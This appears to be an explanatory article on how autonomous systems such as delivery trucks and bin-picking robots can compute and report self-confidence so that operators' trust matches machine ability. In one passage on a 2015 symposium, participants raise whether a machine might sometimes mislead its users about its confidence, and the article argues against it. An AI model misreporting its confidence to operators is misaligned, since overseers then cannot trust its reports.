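# How an autonomous system can show operators its confidence so that they trust it appropriately

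## Machine confidence and appropriate trust

In research on autonomous systems, the operator is the person who assigns tasks to a vehicle, robot or software agent, watches it work and can step in. One operator may supervise several machines. For example, a dispatcher may have six driverless delivery trucks on the road, all out of sight. She can give proper attention to perhaps one truck at a time, so she has to choose which five to leave alone. The trucks send her their positions, speeds, battery levels and sensor readings, and she has to work out which truck is likely to have a problem. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* describes the same problem for people supervising aircraft beyond visual range, who must make sense of complicated telemetry to make safe decisions.

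A truck's software often has better evidence than the dispatcher about whether the truck can complete its task. This evidence may include the age of the map, the disagreement between two sensors, and the share of simulated runs that reached the customer on time. The software can combine such evidence into an estimate of how likely the truck is to succeed and show it on the dispatcher's screen. Researchers call this estimate machine self-confidence. The term comes from psychology, but here it refers to a computed quantity and does not imply that the truck feels anything.

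### What the estimate covers

*Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) defines machine self-confidence as a system's perceived ability to achieve its goals after accounting for uncertainty about the world, its own state, its reasoning and its capacity to act. The truck might fail to make its delivery because a bridge has closed since the last map update, a wheel sensor has drifted, or the route planner ran out of time and returned a poor route.

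A system's confidence that it can meet its goals depends on what somebody has decided counts as success. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) uses the term competency standard for the level of performance that an evaluator, often the operator, sets as good enough. Its running example is a truck that carries doughnuts through a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. Possible standards include a delivery time and an acceptable fraction of damaged doughnuts. The same truck on the same road can deserve high confidence if the deadline is evening but low confidence if it is noon.

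Average reliability differs from confidence because it does not change with current conditions. If a truck has completed 95% of its past runs, that figure is useful evidence, but it is the same on a dry afternoon and in fog. A 5G Technology World article on a programme run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, describes a hypothetical driver choosing between two self-driving cars for a trip at night. The cars' overall records would not settle that choice if one of them had done nearly all its driving by day.

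A classifier's probability for a single label is much narrower than confidence that the system can complete its task. The truck's camera software may correctly label a pedestrian with 97% probability while the truck is stopped at a flooded underpass with no other way round. The probability can also be misleadingly high, because an ordinary classifier divides its probability among the labels it has, even when the object in front of the camera fits none of them.

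In 2018, Israelsen and colleagues proposed a still broader definition of self-confidence, which should reflect how well the planner and its model suit the task. Suppose the truck's planner computes a 95% chance of finishing the whole task. That figure holds only if its model of the roads is accurate. The broader definition seems right, but it makes the score harder to verify. They suggest a scale for the overall score from −1, a complete lack of confidence, to +1, complete confidence. A score of 0.4 is not a frequency, so nobody can check it by counting successes until someone ties the scale to a success rate.

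Operators' confidence in their own skill is different from both the machine's confidence and their trust in the machine. If the dispatcher thinks that a truck has an 80% chance of getting through a junction, she has reason to leave it alone when she gives herself a 60% chance of driving it through remotely, and reason to take over when she gives herself a 95% chance, even though she trusts the truck equally in both cases.

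### Trust that matches ability

The standard vocabulary for how well an operator's trust fits a machine comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that draws on research into trust between people and trust in machines. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, such as delegating a task, accepting a plan or overriding it. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on.

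Operators can trust a system more or less than its abilities justify. Overtrust leads to misuse, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, leads to disuse. Lee and See take the terms misuse and disuse from Parasuraman and Riley. As examples of misuse, they cite the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it flew them into a crash, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. As an example of disuse, they cite paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

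They describe appropriate trust in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the automation's capability. Resolution is how finely that trust varies with capability. A dispatcher with poor resolution trusts her best truck only slightly more than her worst, even if her trust is about right on average. Functional specificity means she judges a truck's functions separately, so she might trust its motorway driving but doubt its parking. Temporal specificity means her trust changes as the truck's capability changes, for example falling when the rain starts and recovering when it stops.

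Without help, operators have the most trouble with resolution and temporal specificity. They can form a rough overall level of trust by watching the trucks for a few weeks, but from the control room they may not see the effect of a dirty sensor on one truck this morning. People also differ, and Lee and See report studies in which some people's trust changed a good deal with the automation's capability while other people's barely changed. A machine's confidence estimate for the current task could give operators the information they cannot see, provided that they use it.

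That proviso is a problem for anyone who measures success by asking people how much they trust a system. *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2018) is a survey of ways in which algorithms can influence trust. It cites an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback about the system's performance tended to raise people's reported trust without a corresponding change in their behaviour. Israelsen and Ahmed conclude that designers should aim to influence behaviour, which others can observe, rather than an attitude that only a questionnaire can measure. This argument works well for evaluation, but the attitude still matters, because a dispatcher who relies on the right trucks only because company rules require it may act differently in situations the rules don't cover.

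### Calibrated confidence and resolution

All this assumes that the machine's estimate is accurate. Israelsen and colleagues distinguish a system's perceived competency from its actual competency, and compare the gap to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill at something to overrate their skill. The comparison is apt in one respect, because the same fault can impair both a system's performance and its estimate of that performance. A truck with a bad map, for example, will use that map both to drive and to estimate its chances.

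Calibration can also describe the machine's reports rather than the person's trust. A system's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the system succeeds, so that about 80% of the tasks it rates at 80% succeed. Calibrated confidence can still be useless for deciding when to step in. If a system succeeds at 80 of 100 tasks and reports 80% every time, its confidence is calibrated, but the operator can't tell which 20 tasks will fail. Suppose a second system also succeeds at 80 of 100, but reports 95% on 80 of the tasks and 20% on the other 20. If 76 of the first group and 4 of the second succeed, this system is equally calibrated. An operator who checks the 20 low-confidence tasks will find 16 of the 20 failures. With the first system, she could only check 20 tasks at random, and would find 4 failures on average.

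Only the second system has resolution, meaning that its confidence separates the tasks that will succeed from those that will fail. Lee and See use the same term for human trust. The two are connected because an operator who relies on the display can distinguish between these tasks no more finely than the display does.

The value of resolution depends on the consequences of mistakes. Suppose stepping in takes the operator 10 minutes and always rescues the task, while a failure wastes an hour. She should step in whenever the expected loss, which is the chance of failure times 60 minutes, exceeds 10 minutes. With the first system, the expected loss is 12 minutes for every task, so she steps in on all 100 and spends 1,000 minutes. With the second, whose trucks drive equally well, it is 3 minutes for each high-confidence task and 48 for each low-confidence one. She steps in on the 20 low-confidence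 tasks, which takes 200 minutes, and loses 240 minutes to four failures among the rest, for a total of 440.

A common measure that responds to both properties is the Brier score. It is the average, over all tasks, of the squared difference between the reported probability of success and the outcome, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better. The first system scores 0.16 and the second 0.07. Since both are perfectly calibrated, the whole gap comes from resolution. Israelsen and colleagues recommend the score for checking a system's predictions about outcomes. A truck whose forecasts overstate or understate its risk of being caught by the gang scores worse than one whose forecasts match the real risk. They also warn that the score does not measure how well the truck drives. A truck that nearly always fails, and predicts that it will, scores very well.

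Checking calibration takes a lot of tasks. Even if 20% is exactly right for each of the 20 doubtful tasks, and the tasks are independent, the number of successes will fall between 1 and 7 about 95% of the time. So one operator on one shift is unlikely to notice that a system is moderately overconfident. The evidence has to come from long records or from simulation, and simulation has the same problem as the bad map, because the simulator may have the same errors as the truck.

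### Reports before, during and after a task

*Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, by Norton, Admoni and colleagues, sorts a robot's self-assessments by whether they come before, during or after a task. The operator has a different decision to make at each stage. An assessment before the task is a prediction, one during it lets the robot or the human adapt, and one afterwards informs later behaviour and learning.

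Before the truck leaves, the dispatcher can approve, delay or cancel the run. This is the calmest time to read a report, and the software usually has time to compute one properly. Israelsen and colleagues' method uses the truck's software to simulate the run many times under its planned way of driving and compare the outcomes with the competency standard. The amount of computation grows with the number and length of the simulated runs. A report made in advance can become outdated because it uses only the information available at the time. If the software produces it at eight o'clock, an overturned lorry may be blocking the main road by ten.

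Reports during the task address this, and operators need them for temporal specificity in Lee and See's sense. But recomputing the estimate at every moment would take a lot of computation. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, present an algorithm that runs a quick statistical test of the system's observations against its model's predictions and uses the result to decide when a new assessment is due. They tested it in a simulated delivery task. Operators might also welcome a display that changes only when something has happened. However, the algorithm calls for a new assessment only when observations depart from predictions, and a truck can drive into trouble while its sensor readings still look normal. The display would then keep showing the old, reassuring estimate.

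After the run, the outcome is known, so a report has to serve another purpose. Israelsen and colleagues give the example of deciding whether the truck needs new software or hardware. Someone can also compare the earlier forecasts with the results at this point and compute a Brier score, so any claim that the next forecast deserves belief depends on the records of finished tasks.

### The 2015 symposium

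Much of this work goes back to a symposium on "Self-Confidence in Autonomous Systems", which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) announced for 12–14 November 2015 in Arlington, Virginia. The organisers came from the University of Colorado Boulder, Duke University and the company Smart Information Flow Technologies. According to the announcement, operators were moving from being "in the loop", as part of the machine's control, to being "on the loop", where they supervise and coordinate. The announcement proposed that a machine should communicate its perceived ability to carry out its tasks. Its definition of self-confidence, which covered uncertainties about the world, the machine itself and its reasoning, was still in use almost word for word three years later.

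Ahmed, Bello and colleagues (2016), in *The 2015 AAAI Fall Symposium Series Reports*, list the three elements the organisers built the sessions around. Task competency covers what a system can do and what it ought to do. Information adequacy concerns whether it has enough information to assess the situation and act. Quantification and expression covers how to put self-confidence into a form people can use and how this affects them. The applications were varied from the beginning. AAAI's list of papers, *Self-Confidence in Autonomous Systems*, includes work on robots that pick parts out of bins, adaptive flight control and language understanding.

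Participants agreed that self-confidence could serve as a shortcut to trust and coordination. They also asked whether a machine should always report it honestly, or whether misleading the user might sometimes help. A designer who adjusts the reported numbers to correct for an operator's habits, such as ignoring anything above 70%, gives up calibration. The correction also fails as soon as the operator notices it or a different operator takes the next shift.

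Early methods relied heavily on human judgement. The approach that Hutchins and colleagues published in 2015 required experts to assign confidence values in advance for the situations a system might meet. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) aims to remove this burden by having the system compute the values. Military & Aerospace Electronics (2019) reported DARPA's call for a programme named Competency-Aware Machine Learning, which sought systems that could assess their own competency at a task and express it in a form people understand. According to Israelsen and colleagues, DARPA asked the teams in the programme to specify how they would check these assessments, including whether a system accurately predicts its level of competency and then keeps to that level.

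According to Ahmed and colleagues, most of the symposium papers used statistical techniques to judge whether a system's information was adequate, while others looked at whether its plan could still work if things went wrong. Bottom-up, or data-driven, methods estimate confidence from the state of the sensors, data and models, while top-down, or goal-based, methods calculate the chance, or the margin, of achieving what the operator wants done. A perception-based display shows either estimate in a form whose meaning the operator sees or feels directly, without reading values and reasoning from them.

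## Confidence built up from sensors, data and models

A bottom-up estimate starts with the parts of a system and works towards the task. When the delivery truck approaches a junction in the rain, its software first measures the quality of each input, such as the age of the map, the number of satellites the positioning receiver can use and the share of the camera image that the rain has blurred. It then estimates the uncertainty of each model that uses those inputs. The positioning software produces a location with a margin of error, and the pedestrian detector produces a probability for each label.

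Those uncertainty figures are only as reliable as the models that produce them. The third step is therefore to compare current readings with the models' predictions, and current conditions with those of past runs. If the truck has never driven in heavy rain at night, a small margin of error calculated in those conditions is less reliable than usual. The software then combines the results into one score or a short list of scores and sends them to the dispatcher.

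These checks don't require information about what the truck is carrying or when the customer expects it, so the same checks can run on every delivery. But this also means that the scores are about the truck and only indirectly about the delivery.

### Values that experts set in advance

Experts can set the scores, as Hutchins, Cummings, Draper and Hughes did in their 2015 paper on "competency boundaries", the limits beyond which a system can no longer do its task. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, describe this early model of self-confidence as having three stages: sensing, optimization and verification, and action. A display called the Trust Annunciator Panel showed the operator the result. The model is a bottom-up method because it starts from the vehicle's own stages, although an expert may also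 have a particular mission in mind when setting a value.

Dividing the vehicle into stages is useful because a low confidence value for sensing in fog calls for a different response from a low value for action when the brakes are worn. But the number of values is a problem. If experts describe each situation by five conditions (say, light, rain, traffic, map age and satellite reception) with four levels each, they have 1,024 combinations to rate. They also can't rate a situation that nobody has thought of.

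Expert judgement still matters when the system computes the values itself. In *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, the computed scores should ideally match an expert designer's assessment of the system's suitability for the task.

### The surprise index

Software can also test a model by calculating how improbable the latest observations are under it. Habbema proposed one such measure, the surprise index, in 1976 in work on medical diagnosis. Zagorecki, Kozniewski and Druzdzel (2015) presented it at the symposium on self-confidence in autonomous systems, in *An Approximation of Surprise Index as a Measure of Confidence*.

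The plain probability of the observations doesn't work well, because it shrinks as the observations become more numerous. Zagorecki and colleagues give the example of a fair coin. Any particular sequence of five tosses has a probability of 1 in 32, and any sequence of twenty has a probability of about 1 in a million, yet the model of the coin is equally correct in both cases. The surprise index instead compares what happened with what else could have happened. For an observation e, it adds up the probabilities of all the outcomes that are less likely than e:

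SI(e) = sum of P(e′) over every outcome e′ for which P(e′) < P(e)

The result lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means a surprising observation. For example, the truck might compare the distances that its camera and its laser scanner give for an object ahead, using a model with these probabilities:

| Outcome | Probability under the model | Surprise index |
|---|---|---|
| Distances agree within 0.5 m | 0.70 | 0.30 |
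| Distances differ by 0.5–2 m | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Distances differ by more than 2 m | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| One sensor gives no distance | 0.02 | 0 |

The index is easy to misread because, despite its name, a higher value means less surprise. Zagorecki and colleagues themselves suggest that a system with several diagnostic models should use the one with the lowest index, which by their definition is the model that fits worst. Equally likely outcomes cause another problem. Every sequence of fair coin tosses has an index of 0, which means the greatest possible surprise, because no sequence is less likely than any other.

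The index also takes a lot of computation. With 20 yes-or-no observations there are about a million combinations to check, and with 40 there are about a trillion. Zagorecki and colleagues propose a shortcut in which the software draws random cases from the model, calculates the logarithm of each case's probability and fits a normal curve to those logarithms. The approximate index is the share of the curve below the value for the real observation. They say the approximation is reliable but report no tests of it.

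Ratheesh, Dagan and colleagues (2023), in *Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making*, found an exact formula for readings whose errors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The software first calculates

ε = (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)

where y is the list of readings, μ is the list of predicted values and Σ is a matrix that describes how large the errors should be and how they vary together. So ε is a squared distance that measures each error against its expected size. The surprise index is the chance that a correct model would produce a larger ε, which comes from the standard chi-square distribution.

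For a single position reading with two coordinates, the index is e^(−ε/2). If the expected error is 3 metres in each direction, and a reading is 3 metres off to the east and 3 metres off to the north, ε is 2 and the index is 0.37. If the reading is 9 metres off in each direction, ε is 18 and the index is about 0.0001. Smaller errors can also produce a low index if they persist. One reading that is 3.6 metres off in each direction has an index of 0.24, which is unremarkable, but 50 readings with errors of that size have a combined index of about 0.003, assuming the errors would be independent under a correct model. A dispatcher watching the truck's position on a map would probably not notice these smaller errors.

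Ratheesh and colleagues tried the formula on a simulated spacecraft that had to stay in orbit around a point in space near the Earth. In the first test, the spacecraft followed its planned path exactly, and they varied the true noise of its sensor in five batches of 100 simulations. The index went to 0 when the true noise was higher than the level assumed in the model, went to 1 when it was lower, and averaged 0.5 when the two matched.

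Under a correct model, the index is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a healthy system should average 0.5. An operator who saw 0.5 on a screen would be likely to misread it as half confident. An index that stays near 1 looks excellent but means that the model overstates the noise.

In the second test, a controller that had learned by trial and error steered the spacecraft, making 15 corrections per orbit. Ratheesh and colleagues used starting positions with the same variance as in the controller's training, then with three and five times that variance. In all three cases the spacecraft stayed close to its orbit for more than two thirds of the period. The index averaged about 0.5 during that time, then fell as the paths diverged, and it fell earlier when the starting positions varied more. In one simulation the index stayed above 0.8 for most of the orbit and dropped sharply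 when the spacecraft began to drift at the end. These results are good evidence that the index can detect a deviation, but weaker evidence that it can give an operator much warning, because it fell as the deviation occurred.

The formula takes more computation with every reading, because each one enlarges the matrix. Ratheesh and colleagues calculated the index at only 100 points along each path, and say that it may be infeasible to compute for large systems or long missions.

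Designers also have to choose how low the index can fall before the software raises an alarm. Zagorecki and colleagues point out that improbable observations can come from a wrong model or from a rare event under a correct one. If the software checks six trucks once a minute over an eight-hour shift and raises an alarm whenever the index is below 0.05, it will raise about 144 false alarms even if every model is correct. A limit of 0.001 cuts that to about three, but small faults then take longer to detect.

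### Confidence in a robot's grasp

Bin-picking is a narrower version of the problem. A factory robot takes loose parts out of a bin one at a time. It must recognise a part, estimate its pose (three numbers for position and three for orientation), and grasp it. An error in the estimated pose misplaces the gripper, and a failed grasp may damage the part or disturb its neighbours, so it is often better to wait until the estimate is good enough. The 2015 symposium included a paper on "task execution confidence" for such robots, meaning confidence that the pick itself will succeed.

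*Enhancing Robotic Unstructured Bin-Picking Performance by Enabling Remote Human Interventions* (Kaipa, Kankanhalli-Nagendra and colleagues, 2016) uses a confidence measure to decide when the robot should ask for help. The software scores the quality of its part recognition and pose estimate. The robot goes ahead if the score is good enough, but if the score predicts a perception failure, it calls a remote operator, who resolves the problem through a special interface. The group tested this approach on a two-armed Baxter robot. In *Addressing Perception Uncertainty Induced Failure Modes in Robotic Bin-Picking*, the same group identifies the main failures at each stage of picking from bins of mixed parts and gives ways to recover from them.

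With this arrangement, the operator does not have to interpret a score, because the designers have already decided which scores require help. They can do this because the robot repeats the same short job and there are few possible requests.

A system's confidence that it has located a part differs from its confidence that it can pick the part up. *A 6D Pose Estimation for Robotic Bin-Picking Using Point-Pair Features with Curvature* uses an 85% match between the part's model and the camera's view as the cut-off for a graspable part. The researchers chose this cut-off from experience, and an 85% match does not mean an 85% chance of a successful grasp. In their test, the robot failed on 5 of 100 grasps, and in three of these the arm touched neighbouring parts first and moved the target. The match score could not reflect this because the software had calculated it before the arm moved.

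A perception score covers more of the risk in some jobs than in others. In *A Dexterous Reorientation Strategy for Precision Picking of Large Thin Objects*, the robot succeeded in 203 of 274 attempts to pick acrylic boards from a cluttered table. The main cause of failure was inaccurate vision, which became worse as the number of boards grew. A good perception score would help more there than with the tubes that the arm knocked out of place.

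In *Simulation Based On-line Evaluation of Singulation Plans to Handle Perception Uncertainty*, Kumbla, Thakar and colleagues use simulation to estimate how likely a plan for separating one part from the rest is to succeed, given the uncertainty in the part's pose. They look for the plan with the shortest expected completion time, which isn't always the one with the fastest motion. With repeated attempts, a plan that takes 8 seconds and works 90% of the time has an expected time of 8.9 seconds, while one that takes 6 seconds and works 60% of the time has an expected time of 10 seconds. The method lies between the bottom-up and top-down approaches because its input is sensor uncertainty but its output concerns the goal.

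### Records of past runs

DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme put more weight on a system's ability to assess its own performance. According to 5G Technology World, the programme's systems should help answer questions such as under what conditions to let a machine do its job or to supervise it, and which machine or combination of machines best suits a task.

All these answers depend on conditions, so a monitor based on experience has to store the conditions of each run along with its outcome. For a new task, it can look up similar runs and report their success rate. It should also report how many runs there were. If one car has completed 58 of 60 night trips without trouble and another has completed 930 of 1,000, the first has the better record, 97% against 93%. But the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 89% to 99% for the first car and about 91% to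 94% for the second, so a cautious passenger might reasonably choose the second.

*TICK*, a system meant to support trust between people and robots, uses a simple form of this record. For each component of the robot, such as speech, motion and grasping, it divides the number of successful trials by the total. The researchers sensibly ran the trials on different days and in varying light, since a success rate from a single afternoon is weak evidence of how the robot will perform in the evening.

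The number of possible conditions is a problem for these records, as it is for experts. With 1,024 combinations, a log of 1,000 runs averages about one run per combination. The software therefore has to pool similar runs, and somebody has to decide what counts as similar. Rain at dusk may be close to rain at noon for a laser scanner but not for a camera.

A long record can also make some measures less sensitive to something new. *Bayesian surprise* measures how much an observation changes a system's beliefs, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) points out that each new observation changes those beliefs less as data accumulate, so the measure can overlook rare but meaningful anomalies.

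Bayesian surprise can fall sharply as a system gathers data. Suppose a truck is estimating the average of a sensor's readings, and a new reading arrives five standard deviations from the current estimate. The Bayesian surprise is about 1 after 10 earlier readings but about 0.01 after 1,000, although the reading is just as strange. The surprise index would be close to 0 both times, because it depends on how improbable the reading is and not on how far the reading moves the estimate. A measure that loses sensitivity with experience would be a poor choice for detecting unfamiliar conditions in a truck with years of records. *Mutual Information Surprise* also discusses a "confidence-corrected" version of Bayesian surprise that stays sensitive however much data the system has, and a "postdictive" version that measures the change in the system's predictions instead of its parameters.

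### Combining the scores

The software has to combine the modules' scores into a single figure the operator can use. Suppose the truck's positioning has a 0.95 chance of working properly throughout the trip, its object detection 0.90 and its route planning 0.80. If the three succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them work is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 0.68. Another common rule is to report the lowest score, which here is 0.80.

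Neither rule is safe in general. Modules in the same truck share a power supply, a map and the weather, so they tend to fail together. Given only the three scores, the chance that all three modules work could be anywhere from 0.65, if their failures never overlap, to 0.80, if they overlap as much as possible. The weakest-module rule gives 0.80, the most optimistic answer.

The way engineers measure the scores can also cause double counting. In the tests of *TICK*, most perception failures were failures to detect objects, and these affected the robot's handling of the objects. If a robot detects objects correctly 90% of the time and its grasps succeed in 80% of all trials, including those in which detection failed, then multiplying the two rates gives 0.72 and counts the detection failures twice. The grasp rate of 0.80 is already the correct figure for the whole job.

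Some scores should never go into the multiplication because they are not probabilities that a module will work. A match of 85% and a surprise index of 0.5 are examples, even though both lie between 0 and 1.

Kozniewski, who contributed to the 2015 surprise index paper, wrote a dissertation that tried confidence measures as weights for combining the outputs of several classifiers. It concludes that such measures can help indicate whether a model suits a given case. Weighting makes sense when several models do the same task, but the truck's modules do different jobs, and excellent positioning can't make up for a planner that returns no route.

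Even a correct figure for the modules would not be the chance that the mission succeeds. If independent modules give 0.68 and the truck can recover from three quarters of module failures by slowing down or trying again, its chance of success with an evening deadline is about 0.92. With the same module scores but a noon deadline that it could not meet even on a perfect run, its chance is 0.

The framework of Israelsen and colleagues avoids some of this by keeping five factors separate. Two of them, model quality and past experience, cover much of the bottom-up evidence. The others are the expected outcome, the quality of the planning algorithm, and alignment quality, or how well the system has understood what the user wants. Israelsen and colleagues develop detailed methods only for the expected outcome and the planning algorithm, which leaves the bottom-up factors among the least developed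 parts of the framework. An operator who receives five separate scores also still has to judge what they mean together.

### What a low score means for the task

The main advantage of bottom-up confidence is that it can detect problems that nobody foresaw. A test for surprise needs only a prediction of normal readings, so engineers don't have to list every possible fault. Ratheesh and colleagues give the example of a misfiring thruster, which could occur in flight without having shown up in the score engineers use to judge the controller's training. Their simulations varied the sensor noise and starting position but did not include a misfire, so its detection is expected but untested. The test can also detect a fault only if it affects something the system measures.

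The objection is that the operator has to infer what the evidence means for the task. If the dispatcher sees that the surprise index for a truck's wheel sensor has fallen to 0.01, she needs to know whether the truck relies on that sensor for positioning, whether the rest of the route requires precise positioning and how much time is left. A dispatcher with six trucks on the road probably doesn't have time to work this out, although an engineer with hours to study one truck could.

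The operator may not need to see the evidence in this form. Conlon and colleagues use the surprise index as a test to trigger a new assessment during a task, so the dispatcher could receive the updated task confidence without seeing the index. Another option is to have a low score produce a request for a particular kind of help, as the bin-picking robot does.

This reply works when the software can correct whatever caused the surprise. If the wheel sensor has drifted but the truck's simulations still assume that it is accurate, a new calculation may give the same 95% as before. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* acknowledges that research on its scores for outcomes and planning has assumed that the models describe the task perfectly. A low surprise index is a reason to doubt that assumption. The software should first revise the model, for instance by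 increasing the wheel sensor's assumed error, and then run the simulations again. If it can't tell which part of the model is wrong, it should send the dispatcher the warning and mark the old 95% as unreliable.

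## Confidence worked out from the operator's goal

A top-down estimate starts with the operator's competency standard, such as a truck delivering doughnuts by noon. The truck's software simulates the trip many times and compares each arrival time with the deadline. It reports high confidence if almost every simulated truck arrives by 11:30, medium confidence if the arrivals fall evenly on either side of noon, and low confidence if most are after noon.

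Confidence based on the dispatcher's goal refers to the delivery itself, so the dispatcher doesn't have to work out how a drifting wheel sensor affects the chance of meeting the noon deadline. But the software needs a model of the whole task, including the roads, the truck and the motorcycle gang.

Israelsen and colleagues' Factorized Machine Self-Confidence framework is the most developed version of this approach. They compare it with engineering, where a designer's confidence in a structure grows with the margin by which its capabilities exceed its requirements, and shrinks as uncertainty increases.

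### A task the software can simulate

The framework is mainly for software that plans with a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a task in which a system makes a series of choices whose results depend partly on chance. For the delivery truck, each state consists of the positions of the truck and the gang. The actions are to go straight, turn left, turn right, go back or stay put. A transition model gives the probability of each possible next state after each action. In some of the experiments by Israelsen and colleagues, for example, the truck reaches its intended junction 70% of the time and otherwise ends up at a different neighbouring one.

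The last part of the description is a set of rewards, which are points for good and bad events. In the basic version of the example, the truck loses 100 points for every time step on the road, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it and gains 1,000 on arrival. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, and a solver is an algorithm that searches for a policy with a high expected total reward.

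"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. So if the gang has learned the truck's habits over the past week, the model won't reflect this unless the designers add the gang's knowledge to the state.

To simulate one delivery, the software starts from the present state, takes the action the policy gives, and draws the next state at random from the transition model. It repeats the last two steps until the truck arrives or the gang catches it, then adds up the rewards. Israelsen and colleagues simulated 10,000 deliveries on one road network. The totals formed two clusters, one for successful deliveries and one for captures, and captures were slightly more common. The policy was the best possible for that network, so the poor results meant the task itself was hard.

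### The five factors

Each of the framework's five factors answers a different question about the truck and its task.

| Factor | Question | Can the software compute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | If the truck follows its policy, will the results meet the standard? | Yes, from simulated runs |
| Solver quality | How good is the policy compared with one from a more powerful solver? | Yes, from simulated runs and a trained predictor |
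| Model and data validity | Does the model match the world? | For some kinds of model, given records of real runs |
| Alignment with user intent | Did the software turn the operator's wishes into the right task? | In part: methods exist for checking rewards, but not for checking that the model covers everything relevant |
| Historical performance and experience | What do past runs suggest, including those of other trucks? | Not yet; there are only proposals |

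Outcome assessment and solver quality are easier to compute because they take the model as given. The software can simulate a policy inside a model, but simulation can't show whether somebody chose the right states and rewards for that model. Those choices reflect what the operator wants and what the designers know, neither of which is available as a number.

Improving one factor can worsen another. A more detailed map for the truck should raise model validity, but it also gives the solver more states to search. Unless the solver also gets more time, its policy may be further from the best one.

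### The margin above the standard

Israelsen and colleagues give two main reasons not to report the expected total reward, which a solver already works with, as confidence. An average hides the spread of results, so a safe delivery and a gamble can look the same. The size of the rewards is also arbitrary. If the designers multiplied every reward by ten, the truck would drive exactly the same way, but its "confidence" would be ten times as large.

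They use a measure from finance instead, which analysts use to rate an investment by its gains and losses around a target. If R is the total reward of a run and R* is the standard, the software calculates

expected excess = the average of R − R* over all runs, counting runs below the standard as 0

expected shortfall = the average of R* − R over all runs, counting runs above the standard as 0

The ratio of excess to shortfall can be anything from 0 to infinity, so they convert it to a scale from −1 to +1:

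score = (excess − shortfall) / (excess + shortfall)

For example, suppose a robot's simulated runs earn +10 with probability 0.6, +2 with probability 0.2 and −20 with probability 0.2.

| | R* = 0 | R* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected excess | 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.4 | 0.6 × 5 = 3 |
| Expected shortfall | 0.2 × 20 = 4 | 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 25 = 5.6 |
| Ratio | 1.6 | 0.54 |
| Score | 0.23 | −0.30 |
| Chance of meeting the standard | 80% | 60% |

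The robot, its plan and its surroundings are the same in both columns. Its score falls from mild confidence to doubt only because the operator sets a higher standard. For the truck, a standard of 0 means arriving within about ten time steps without capture, and a standard of 500 means arriving within about five.

An operator could easily misread the score in the last row. At R* = 5 the score is negative, although the robot meets the standard in 60% of runs. This is because the score also reflects how badly runs fail, and the −20 outcome is far below the standard. The excess minus the shortfall always equals the average reward minus the standard, so the score is positive exactly when the average reward is above the standard.

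Whether this is a fault depends on the task. If −20 stands for a wrecked robot, the operator should want the score to reflect that. If a late robot has failed no matter how late it is, Israelsen and colleagues suggest replacing the ratio with the odds of meeting the standard. In the example, the odds are 4 to 1 at R* = 0 and 1.5 to 1 at R* = 5, which the same conversion turns into scores of 0.6 and 0.2. A score s in this version corresponds to a success rate of (1 + s)/2, so a score of 0.4 means a 70% success rate, which anyone with enough records can check.

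A single score also can't distinguish some very different risks. When the standard is 0, an even chance of gaining or losing 1 point gives a score of 0, and so does an even chance of gaining or losing 1,000. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the software could repeat the calculation for a range of standards and show the resulting curve. That would help an engineer, but a dispatcher with six trucks would have to read six curves.

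The score was higher for easier tasks in their simulations, which ran the truck 1,000 times on each of three road networks. On the first network, the truck could not avoid capture, and the score indicated no chance of success. On the second, which had few routes to the goal, the score was still low. On the third, which had several escape routes, the score was much higher.

### Solver quality

A low outcome score can mean that the task is hard or that the software has planned it badly. An exact solver looks at every state and action, but a large road network has too many, so the truck's software explores possible futures from the truck's current position until its planning time runs out. When Israelsen and colleagues stopped a solver too early on the network with several escape routes, every simulated run had a total reward below zero and the outcome score was −1. The score was accurate for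 that policy, but a dispatcher who thought the roads were the problem would cancel a delivery that only needed more planning time.

Solver quality is meant to tell these cases apart. Israelsen and colleagues compare the truck's policy with that of a "trusted" solver, which uses more time, memory or processing power than the truck has available. The best possible policy would be an ideal benchmark, but if the truck had it, the truck would use it. Before the truck goes into service, engineers run the trusted solver on many sample tasks and record the rewards its policies achieve in simulation. They then train a model to predict those rewards from features of the task, such as the number of junctions. For a new delivery, the truck's software simulates the truck's own policy and compares the rewards with the model's prediction.

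The comparison considers which policy earns more on average and how much the two sets of rewards overlap. The software measures overlap with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. It also divides the gap between the averages by the range of rewards in the training tasks. Without this step, two policies that reliably earn 1 point and 2 points would look completely different, even if rewards on other tasks ran from −1,000 to 1,000. The final score ranges from 0 to 2, and 1 means the truck's solver is as good as the trusted one.

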